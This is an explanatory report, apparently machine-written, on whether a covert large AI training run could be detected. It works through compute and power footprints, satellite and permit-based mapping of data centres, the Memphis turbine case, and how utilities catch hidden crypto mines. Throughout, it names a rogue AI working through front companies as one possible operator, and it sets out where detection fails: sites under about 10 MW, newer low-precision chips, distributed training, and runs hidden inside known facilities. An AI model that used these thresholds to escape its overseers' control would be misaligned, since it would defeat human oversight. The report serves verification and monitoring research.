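# Whether a large covert AI training run would be noticed

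## How big a large training run is, and who could see it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It acquires its abilities in a training run, in which specialised chips, often thousands of them, adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. Developers then use more computing for post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or work through problems at length. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, a separate job that can use the same chips.

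A covert training run is one whose operator does not declare it and tries to keep others from recognising it. The operator might be a company, a government or a rogue AI, meaning an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that acts outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. An AI system cannot sign a lease or open a bank account in its own name, so a rogue one would have to use machines without permission or work through a front, which is a company or person that buys, rents or signs on behalf of someone who stays hidden. Nobody has reported a covert training run, but researchers have measured ordinary ones in some detail, and the chips, electricity and money these use give a fair idea of what a covert one would have to hide.

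### Counting a run in FLOP

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster, which is a group of chips working together on one job.

Few developers publish the total, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, sets out two methods in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*: count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, or work from the hardware and the time. The second method uses a short formula:

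total FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. In one of its worked examples, iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, that is 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

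The usual yardstick today is a later Nvidia chip, the H100. NVIDIA (2024) rates it at 2,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (using 16 binary digits for each number), but only with a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. Without the shortcut, the rate is half that, about 10^15 FLOP/s. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP, so two or three could repeat the whole iGPT-L training run in that time.

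Dividing larger totals by that number gives the footprint of larger runs. All figures in the table are calculated for a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation. The first four rows use H100s at 16-bit precision, and the last repeats the 10^26 run on Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip, at 8-bit precision.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Chip-hours | Rent at $3.39 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 H100s | 0.35 MW | 0.7 million | $2.4 million |
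| 10^25 | 2,900 H100s | 3.5 MW | 6.9 million | $24 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 H100s | 35 MW | 69 million | $235 million |
| 5×10^26 | 145,000 H100s | 175 MW | 347 million | $1.2 billion |
| 10^26 | 1,650 Rubins | 4 MW | 4 million | – |

The utilisation figure matters more than it may seem to. At 30% the 10^26 run needs 39,000 H100s, and at 50% it needs 23,000.

The table's H100 rows assume 1.2 kW of power per chip, although the H100 itself is rated at only 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that rating by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.4 kW per chip at peak. At the 96 large AI data centres that Epoch AI maps, average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. The table's 1.2 kW lies between the average and the peak, and at full load the power figures in those rows would be about 15% higher.

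The rent column is the least certain. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a market median of $3.39 an hour, but it appears on the website of a company that rents out chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023 that includes the H100, while IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid H100s on Amazon's cloud at $5.97. The 10^26 run would cost $110 million at the lower price and $415 million at the higher. Prices also change quickly, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents in the spring of 2026. A customer who wants 29,000 chips at once is in a different market from one who wants eight.

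Buying hardware takes far more money up front than renting it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, needed 300 MW of power and used hardware that cost $7 billion, or 1.5 kW and $35,000 per chip. At the same price per chip, the hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $1 billion, and for a run of 10^25 about $100 million.

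These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use computing power for experiments beforehand, often more than for the run itself, and an operator who could not copy a published recipe would have to run such experiments too. The table is therefore closer to a minimum for a given chip and duration than to what a whole project would need.

### Where known models fall

Epoch AI's compute estimates for real models have large error bars. According to its documentation, a "confident" figure may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by 10 and a "speculative" one by about 31. Where a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some errors were much larger, as with DeepSeek-V2, where the method gave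 4.6×10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

The training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, is easier to estimate because the company published the inputs for the counting method. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two to produce a prediction and four to work out the corrections. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, equivalent to running about 950 H100s for 100 days, at little more than 1 MW.

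Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used more, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, equal to about 6,100 H100s running for 100 days. This figure rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration, and Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. Epoch AI rates its estimate for xAI's Grok 3, 4.6×10^26, as more reliable because Musk and xAI had said a good deal about the cluster. The largest known run as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, was xAI's Grok 4 at approximately 5×10^26 (the fourth row of the table). *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10^27. That is an informal guess based on the power available to each company, but if it is roughly right, Grok 4 is no longer the largest.

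GPT-5 has no training compute figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, but the later article puts its cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which was about $500 million. That suggests GPT-4.5 used well over the listed amount. GPT-5's compute could therefore be anywhere below GPT-4.5's, which is itself uncertain.

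Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5's smaller size is also relevant to covert runs. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data. It expects the largest developers to return to bigger runs, but someone content with an older level of ability now needs a much smaller run to reach it.

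Large declared runs are also becoming common. Epoch AI's table, which goes up to mid-2025, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU AI Act's extra duties begin. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in several American state laws, by the start of 2027. By then, a run that would have been the largest in the world in 2024 would be one of a few dozen.

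### What shrinks the footprint

A longer training run needs proportionally fewer chips. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 270 days instead of 100 takes 10,700 H100s drawing 13 MW, and the rent stays the same because the number of chip-hours does. Epoch AI estimates that each year training methods improve about threefold and the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold, so a commercial developer planning a run longer than roughly nine months (the range is 6 to 14) would do better to wait and start later with better tools. That estimate describes companies in a race. A hidden operator willing to finish with a somewhat outdated model could use a smaller site for longer, but others would have more time to notice it.

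The chip generation makes a bigger difference. For a 100 MW site, NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined 16-bit speed of 1.6×10^20 FLOP/s. That is 4×10^15 FLOP/s and 2.5 kW per chip, four times the speed of an H100 for about twice the power. With these chips, the 10^26 FLOP run needs 7,200 chips and 18 MW.

Lower precision further reduces the chips and power needed. As a rule of thumb, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits used for each number doubles a chip's speed, and AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. According to the LessWrong post, 8-bit is probably now the standard for pretraining the largest models. Rubin gains more than the rule of thumb predicts because Nvidia designed it around short formats. Its 8-bit speed is 1.75×10^16 FLOP/s, more than four times its 16-bit speed. At that speed, the run would need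 1,650 chips and about 4 MW, as the last row of the table shows. With Nvidia's 4-bit training format, the same calculation gives about 830 chips and 2 MW. But both estimates use the manufacturer's peak speeds, and it is far from clear that a developer could pretrain a large model entirely at 4 bits, or maintain 40% utilisation while doing so.

Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as one FLOP, the same as a 16-bit operation, so a total of 10^26 FLOP no longer corresponds to a particular amount of hardware. It can mean 29,000 chips or fewer than 2,000, depending on when and how the run took place. Counts in H100-equivalents, which express computing speed as a number of H100s, also depend on the precision used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips at 8 bits. The choice hardly matters for most chips, but a Rubin equals four H100s at 16-bit precision and nearly nine at 8-bit.

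In 2023 a 10^26 FLOP run needed a 35 MW site, well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellite mapping starts to work. On 2026 chips it can need less than 10 MW. Better methods also reduce the computing needed. If their threefold yearly improvement held for three years, matching GPT-4 would take about 1/27 of its original computing, or 8×10^23 FLOP, which is about 225 H100s running for 100 days. This extrapolates from an average trend and is not a measurement, but it means that the FLOP used in a run can quickly become a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

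### Who is placed to notice

Whether anyone would notice a covert run involves three questions, and answering one often leaves the others open. The first is whether anyone knows that the data hall or block of rented chips exists. The second is whether anyone recognises the work as training rather than inference, cryptocurrency mining or scientific computing. The third is whether anyone identifies the real operator, who may not be the company on the contract.

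A training run can go unnoticed even in a well-known data centre. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is one of the best-documented AI data centres in the world, and nobody disputes who owns it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that it could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. One such run would take up the whole site for a little over a day, or a small part of it for three months. Someone outside the fence who knew everything about the building would still not know that the run had happened. By contrast, a single job might fill a rented warehouse with 3,000 chips, but few people would know that the warehouse was there.

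Seven kinds of observer stand close enough to see something, and each has one main thing to go on.

| Observer | What it sees |
|---|---|
| Electricity supplier | The load at a connection, in megawatts, hour by hour |
| Chip maker or reseller | Who orders chips, and where the first delivery goes |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Which customer holds which machines, and for how long |
| Bank | Payments between named account holders |
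| Regulator | What operators declare in their filings |
| Intelligence agency | Private communications and the reports of informants |
| Independent researcher | Public traces such as satellite images, permits and customs statistics |

Chip makers have the widest view of who buys the hardware for large training runs. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and Nvidia's designs account for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count. Every covert run on modern chips therefore uses hardware that a handful of firms originally sold. Those firms lose track of the chips, or at least know less about where they are, once the first buyer resells them.

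Cloud operators are the next group that might notice a large run. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a customer who rents has a good chance of using one of them or a firm that does business with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which leaves over 4 million outside the five. A run of 10^26 operations on H100s would occupy less than 1% of those. For comparison, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

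A missing 29,000 chips would not stand out in totals of that size, so a search that starts from the world's stock of chips needs records of individual sales and locations.

Independent researchers have published the most, and their work gives a rough idea of how much public evidence reveals. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, rankings and news reports and found about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. Based on chip sales, they estimate that this was 10–20% of existing capacity. They could find about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs on record. Most owners had no reason to hide these machines and some had good reason to publicize them, so such a search would find a smaller share of deliberately hidden clusters. Epoch AI has since added satellite mapping and a database of chip imports based on customs records (updated in November 2026), which reveal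 things that no one announces.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that a rival was keeping to a treaty. It recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find, the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, and chips are more closely tied to the activity a treaty would restrict. Another reason is that distributed training (training one model on groups of chips in separate places) lets many small sites act as one. The paper gives a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a large run in this way. With H100s, such a site would draw about 6 MW.

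They doubt that training can be recognised from outside signals such as power consumption. They assume that the party hiding it is a state with ample money and expertise, which can disguise its readings. A rogue AI working through a front would probably have less money, and would depend on landlords, suppliers and cloud companies it did not control. Its technical skill is harder to guess. Their pessimism may therefore apply only in part.

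Scher and Thiergart also rate whistleblowers and staff interviews as likely to be effective, but these methods look less likely to expose a rogue AI than the government projects they studied. A government project on this scale employs engineers who know what they are building, and any of them might talk. An AI system that did the engineering itself would need people only for physical work and signing documents, and the electrician who wired the hall might know no more about its purpose than the electricity supplier does.

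## Satellite images and permits in Epoch AI's map of large data centres

Satellite images can help an outsider learn that a data hall exists. Epoch AI estimates the power and computing at each of the 96 large AI data centres on its public map. It also publishes its method, so an outsider can follow each step of the search and see where it fails.

### From a news story to a count of chips

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually first learns of a data centre from a company announcement, a news report, another database or social media, rather than from satellite images. For example, it learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. It can also find one site while looking for another, as when it came across Amazon and Microsoft buildings during a search for a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio.

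A news story may name only the county a data centre is in. In the Mississippi case, the researchers searched satellite images of Madison County until they found a large patch of freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI buys commercial images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on a cooling unit.

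Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, line the walls. Power from the grid comes in through a substation, which in the United States is normally an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China it is often inside its own building. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

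Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and many American local governments post these permits online. A permit gives at least the number of generators and their capacity, and often the address, the number of planned buildings and the owner, but the named owner may be a shell company. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, writes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often work through opaque holding companies for as long as they can, and gives Meta's Wildcat LLC as an example.

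The next step turns cooling into power. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment gives a fair idea of how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and width of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas follow:

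IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI sets peak PUE at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

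Last comes the number of chips:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead factor, about 1.74 for chips not made by Nvidia, covers the rest of the server and the networking. Epoch AI usually does not know which chips a building holds, so it infers them from its estimates of what the owner has been buying, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For instance, it treats a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 as full of Nvidia B200s.

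### Google's site in Omaha

Epoch AI has used this method to date the construction of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, reports that contractors began clearing the land in November 2021. It estimates that the first building opened in April 2024, because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around the building had looked finished for five. The second building followed in November 2024. The third had its backup generators in place and fans on two of its cooling towers in October 2025, and was almost complete by May 2026, so Epoch AI estimates that it opened at the end of June.

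Each of the three buildings has an estimated 79 MW of IT power, for a site total of 237 MW. At the default PUE of 1.2, the whole facility would draw up to about 284 MW. Dividing one building's 79 MW by 1.74 gives about 45 MW for the chips alone.

The computing estimate depends heavily on which chips Epoch AI assumes. The first building adds 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third adds 111,000, although both have the same power. This is because Epoch AI assumes that buildings with later opening dates hold newer generations of Google's own AI chips. The site's total is 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.93×10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

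Epoch AI is sure that Google owns the chips. It lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user but marks that entry as speculative.

### How accurate the estimates are

In principle, the real capacity of a cooling unit can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but the errors Epoch AI has found are smaller. Where it could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI also estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. This probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data.

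Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in one of them, a Google building in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives 210.5 MW for these, and a permit document gives nearly the same figure. This is the capacity of the towers, not the power of the chips inside. Epoch AI's final figures for a site draw on several kinds of evidence, and for Omaha they are much lower per building.

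Misidentified equipment can cause far larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The best protection is to have several sources for the same site. For OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, which put the power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

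### How much of the world the map covers

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its map covered 46% of the AI computing in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The missing half may not be hard to find. Epoch AI mostly adds the largest sites first and, with some exceptions, leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Most of its sites are in the United States, where permits are often online, and 14 are in Texas. Coverage of other countries is growing, and the fifth-largest site by power is in Malaysia. The 46% therefore reflects Epoch AI's progress so far and is a poor guide to the share of data centres a determined search could find.

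Epoch AI warns that some data centres are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them. It expects these to be mainly sites under 100 MW, which are numerous and could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The sites on its map average 157 MW of IT power, though a few are under 50 MW. Amazon's standard building poses a different problem because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips run hotter.

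The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful that satellite images can find unknown data centres. Its report concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 MW and recommends the images mainly for following construction at a known address. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and even a very large one may look too generic to pick out without a tip. The images are useful for checking claims, though. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

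### Why small sites look like everything else

Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is a separate problem from finding the site. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that it recognised every data centre in the sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed every one below. The sample included only four data centres below 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and a note on one of the two smallest describes it as a small university cluster.

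With only four small sites, a classifier that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also has nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the point at which recognition fails could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, which makes the perfect score there hard to judge. If there were only ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly flags. This rate matters at least as much in a search across a whole country, since even 1% of 100,000 large buildings would be 1,000 false alarms.

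Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis explains why a limit of around 10 MW is plausible. For three sizes of site, they consider what cooling equipment an observer would see and how many other American commercial buildings have the same equipment.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Heat to remove | Equipment outside | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to about 18,500 m², and 43% of larger ones |
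| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW. The chips for a 10 MW site fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. A row of tall towers on the ground beside such a small building is unusual, because cooling towers are mostly found at much larger buildings, and small buildings that have them tend to use compact rooftop units.

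At 1 MW the operator would use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. Koopmanschap and Barten call such a plant on a small or medium-sized building unremarkable, but their figures support this less firmly than they suggest. Only 3% of buildings have central chillers, and most of those are big, so a chiller on a small building is somewhat unusual. Still, the United States has millions of commercial buildings, and 3% of them is far too many to visit.

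An installation of 100 H100-equivalents has no distinctive features to look for in a satellite image, because it fits into a 12-metre shipping container and is cooled by the kind of unit found behind a shop. Photographs from an aircraft or drone show finer detail and can show a site from an angle, but they still show only the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They do not extend this conclusion to deliberately concealed sites. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on a single open study, Clymer's, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods that public research does not reflect.

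Another weakness is that the visible signs depend on a site's heat rather than its computing power. A 10 MW site full of Rubin chips would do the work of 16,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and 35,000 at 8-bit. If the visual detection limit stays near 10 MW, more computing will fit beneath it with each generation of chips.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Some sites become known because they disturb people living nearby. In spring 2024, xAI began building its Colossus cluster in a poor, mostly Black part of Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines.

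The first public evidence came from several sources. In July 2024 a user of the social network X with no connection to xAI posted satellite images of the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, asked the county for any records about the address, and a county attorney replied on 1 August that the health department had no applications to build or operate anything there. On 10 August the Daily Memphian, a local newspaper, reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) that the turbines had no air permit.

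On 26 August the centre's lawyers and four local groups wrote to the county's health officer. In their letter, *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024), they counted at least 18 turbines in commercial satellite images and put the combined capacity at about 100 MW. They identified the four largest, of 16 MW each, from a newspaper photograph taken at the edge of the property. They were less sure of the other 14. A news report gave these as 2.5 MW each, but its source was apparently the X user. If the report was right, these 14 alone could produce 35 MW, enough for the 10^26 FLOP run on H100s.

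A person close to xAI had told the newspaper that the company could run the turbines for 364 days without a permit. The groups replied that the exemption does not cover turbines of that size. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines in January 2025.

The groups' aerial photograph from 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines, and the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number...* gave their combined capacity as 422 MW, about as much as a nearby public power plant. In April, a thermal camera on a second flight showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat. The mayor had said that only 15 were in use, according to the software developer Willison, who cites the *Guardian*. In July the county approved 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025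 shows 12.

The same thing happened a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI moved 27 turbines there in late 2025 to power its second data centre, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that journalists used a thermal drone to film the turbines running. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in 2026.

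Colossus was never a secret, and Musk promoted it, so Memphis is an easier test of what neighbours notice than a covert site would be. Even so, the permitting authority had no file on the turbines, and for part of the time the publicly reported number was about half the real one. Memphis had failed the national ozone standard three years running, and the groups that counted the turbines were worried about smog and already followed local air quality closely. Their evidence covered the number of turbines, their size and whether they were hot. It did not show what the chips were computing, which the groups had no reason to investigate.

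### Which runs a satellite search would reach

The run of 5×10^26 FLOP on H100s is the easiest to find of those in the previous section's footprint table. It draws 175 MW, which requires a site larger than the average on Epoch AI's map, and construction on that scale usually produces permits and news reports as well as a visible building.

The 10^26 run on H100s is a borderline case. Its 35 MW site would probably be recognisable as a data centre to anyone who looked at the right image. But the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images most useful at 50–100 MW, and Epoch AI expects to overlook sites under 100 MW. Whether anyone looked would depend on a permit, a complaint or a tip.

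On present evidence, the runs of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, at 0.35 and 3.5 MW, are too small to detect by satellite. Clymer's classifier missed a site of almost exactly 3.5 MW. The 10^26 FLOP run on Rubin chips, at about 4 MW, is also too small.

All of this assumes the run has a building to itself. If it takes place inside a known data centre, as in the earlier example of Microsoft's Atlanta site, the satellite image shows nothing new.

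The map also does not always identify who is using a data centre. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon under deals that are often secret, so ownership is weak evidence of who uses a building. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely even to tell AI data centres from other kinds. They see more promise in infrared images, because a data centre that runs day and night may stay within a narrow range of temperatures. Commercial infrared satellites are improving, and HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can show details 3.5 metres across. A steady temperature is evidence that machines are running, but it does not distinguish training from inference, and a building full of cryptocurrency miners would probably look much the same.

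## Hidden cryptocurrency mines and what electricity suppliers notice

Cryptocurrency mines resemble a covert training run because both fill a room or hall with chips that draw a constant load and produce a lot of heat. Miners run specialised machines day and night to solve numerical puzzles by guessing, and a network such as Bitcoin pays new coins to whoever finds an answer first. Many miners also have a reason to hide, because they steal their electricity or their government has banned mining. Police and utilities have caught thousands of them, so mining is the nearest thing to a test of what an electricity supplier notices.

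### China after the 2021 ban

The Chinese government banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) tracks each country's monthly hashrate, the number of guesses its mining machines make per second. China's reported hashrate fell to practically zero in July and August, then returned to 30.47 EH/s (30.47 × 10^18 guesses per second) in September. That was 22.29% of the world total, second only to the United States. In January 2022 China's share was 21.11%.

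Converting hashrate to megawatts requires knowing the machines' efficiency, which varied widely. The best machines on sale in 2021 used about 30 joules per trillion guesses, while older models needed about 100. China's September hashrate would therefore have taken 900 to 3,000 MW, as much as 26 to 87 sites of the size needed for a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s. Estimates of Bitcoin's total electricity use do not narrow the range much. *Bitcoin electricity consumption* (Neumueller, 2023) explains that Cambridge revised its own index after evidence that it periodically overestimated consumption.

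The September jump is too abrupt to show when machines were switched on. As the Cambridge researchers point out, nobody can find or build hidden halls for a fifth of the world's mining in a month. Their location data come from mining pools, through which miners combine their guesses and share the reward. Pools infer a miner's location from the internet connection, so a miner who connects through a relay in another country appears to be there. Germany had a reported share of 3.06% and Ireland 1.97%, although the researchers know of no significant mining in either. They think many Chinese miners probably kept mining through the summer behind foreign relays and later went back to nearby ones. Miners have a reason to prefer nearby relays, because a slow connection can cost them the reward for a correct answer.

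The sample is also weak, because the pools that supply the data represent less than half of Bitcoin's hashrate, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and most of them once had their headquarters in China. The September share could therefore be much too high or much too low.

A second estimate, from the mining data service Hashrate Index, depends less on internet addresses. It combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software installed on them, according to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. The company's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* puts China at 14.1% of the world total in late 2025, more than four years after the ban, or about 145 EH/s. At 17.5 joules per trillion guesses for a recent machine and 30 for an older one, that rate takes 2,500 to 4,400 MW.

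So a government that controls its own power grid has not eliminated gigawatt-scale mining. The government may still have noticed much of this mining, as these figures don't show what grid companies or local officials knew. According to the Cambridge researchers, underground miners mostly used small, scattered sites and off-grid power.

Researchers knew that the Chinese machines existed somewhere because the pace at which the Bitcoin network solves its puzzles reveals the world's total hashrate. There is no comparable way to tell how much AI training is happening worldwide.

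### Stolen power in Malaysia

Malaysia offers better evidence of how the authorities find individual sites. Mining is not a crime there, according to Hassan's *Malaysia Loses $1.1 Billion to Crypto Mining Electricity Theft*, so the cases concern theft of electricity from the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB). Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) gives the official count as 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025, with losses of 4.57 billion ringgit (RM), about $1.1 billion. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) separately reports 3,049 police raids between 2022 and May 2026, with 629 arrests and 75,578 machines seized, or about 25 machines per raid.

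A utility can detect theft without knowing what the power is for. It compares the electricity entering a local line with the total on the customers' meters, and a large gap means somebody is taking unmetered power. The Malaysian utility TNB has added smart-meter monitoring, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025) reports that TNB also keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. TNB joins the police on raids as well.

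One recent case shows how small these sites are. In July 2026 police in the southern state of Johor raided three houses and a shop-house and seized 71 machines. According to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026), the miners had bypassed the meters and had been operating for about a month before the raids, which police and TNB based on shared intelligence. Iranian figures for mining equipment imply 2.1 to 3.3 kW per machine, so each building would have drawn roughly 40 to 60 kW, less than a hundredth of the 10 MW at which satellite mapping starts to work.

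A month was probably quick for finding a mine. Over the previous eighteen months, Johor police had seized 158 machines at 16 premises, where TNB had lost nearly RM1 million. The July machines cost the utility about RM950 each per month. If the earlier ones cost the same, they had run for between six and seven months on average. National losses average about RM330,000 per premises, or 19 months at the July rate of RM17,000 per building per month. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) describes another case in which two houses also cost about RM17,000 a month each. These estimates are crude, because larger premises run up losses faster and TNB calculates its own losses. Still, both averages are longer than the 100 days assumed for the training runs in the earlier table.

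The deputy minister's figure of RM700 million a year corresponds to about 61,000 machines at the Johor rate, drawing 130 to 200 MW. A 5×10^26 FLOP run on H100s would need about the same power, 175 MW, but in one place or a few.

Finding a building did not always lead to the people in charge. The three men arrested in Johor appear to have been a manager and two technicians, each paid about RM5,000 a month, and police were still looking for others. The electricity account may also be in a landlord's name. The deputy minister advised owners to transfer accounts to their tenants, and Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, reports that landlords of houses used for mining face claims for hundreds of thousands of ringgit. A rogue AI using a front would be similarly removed from the name on the bill.

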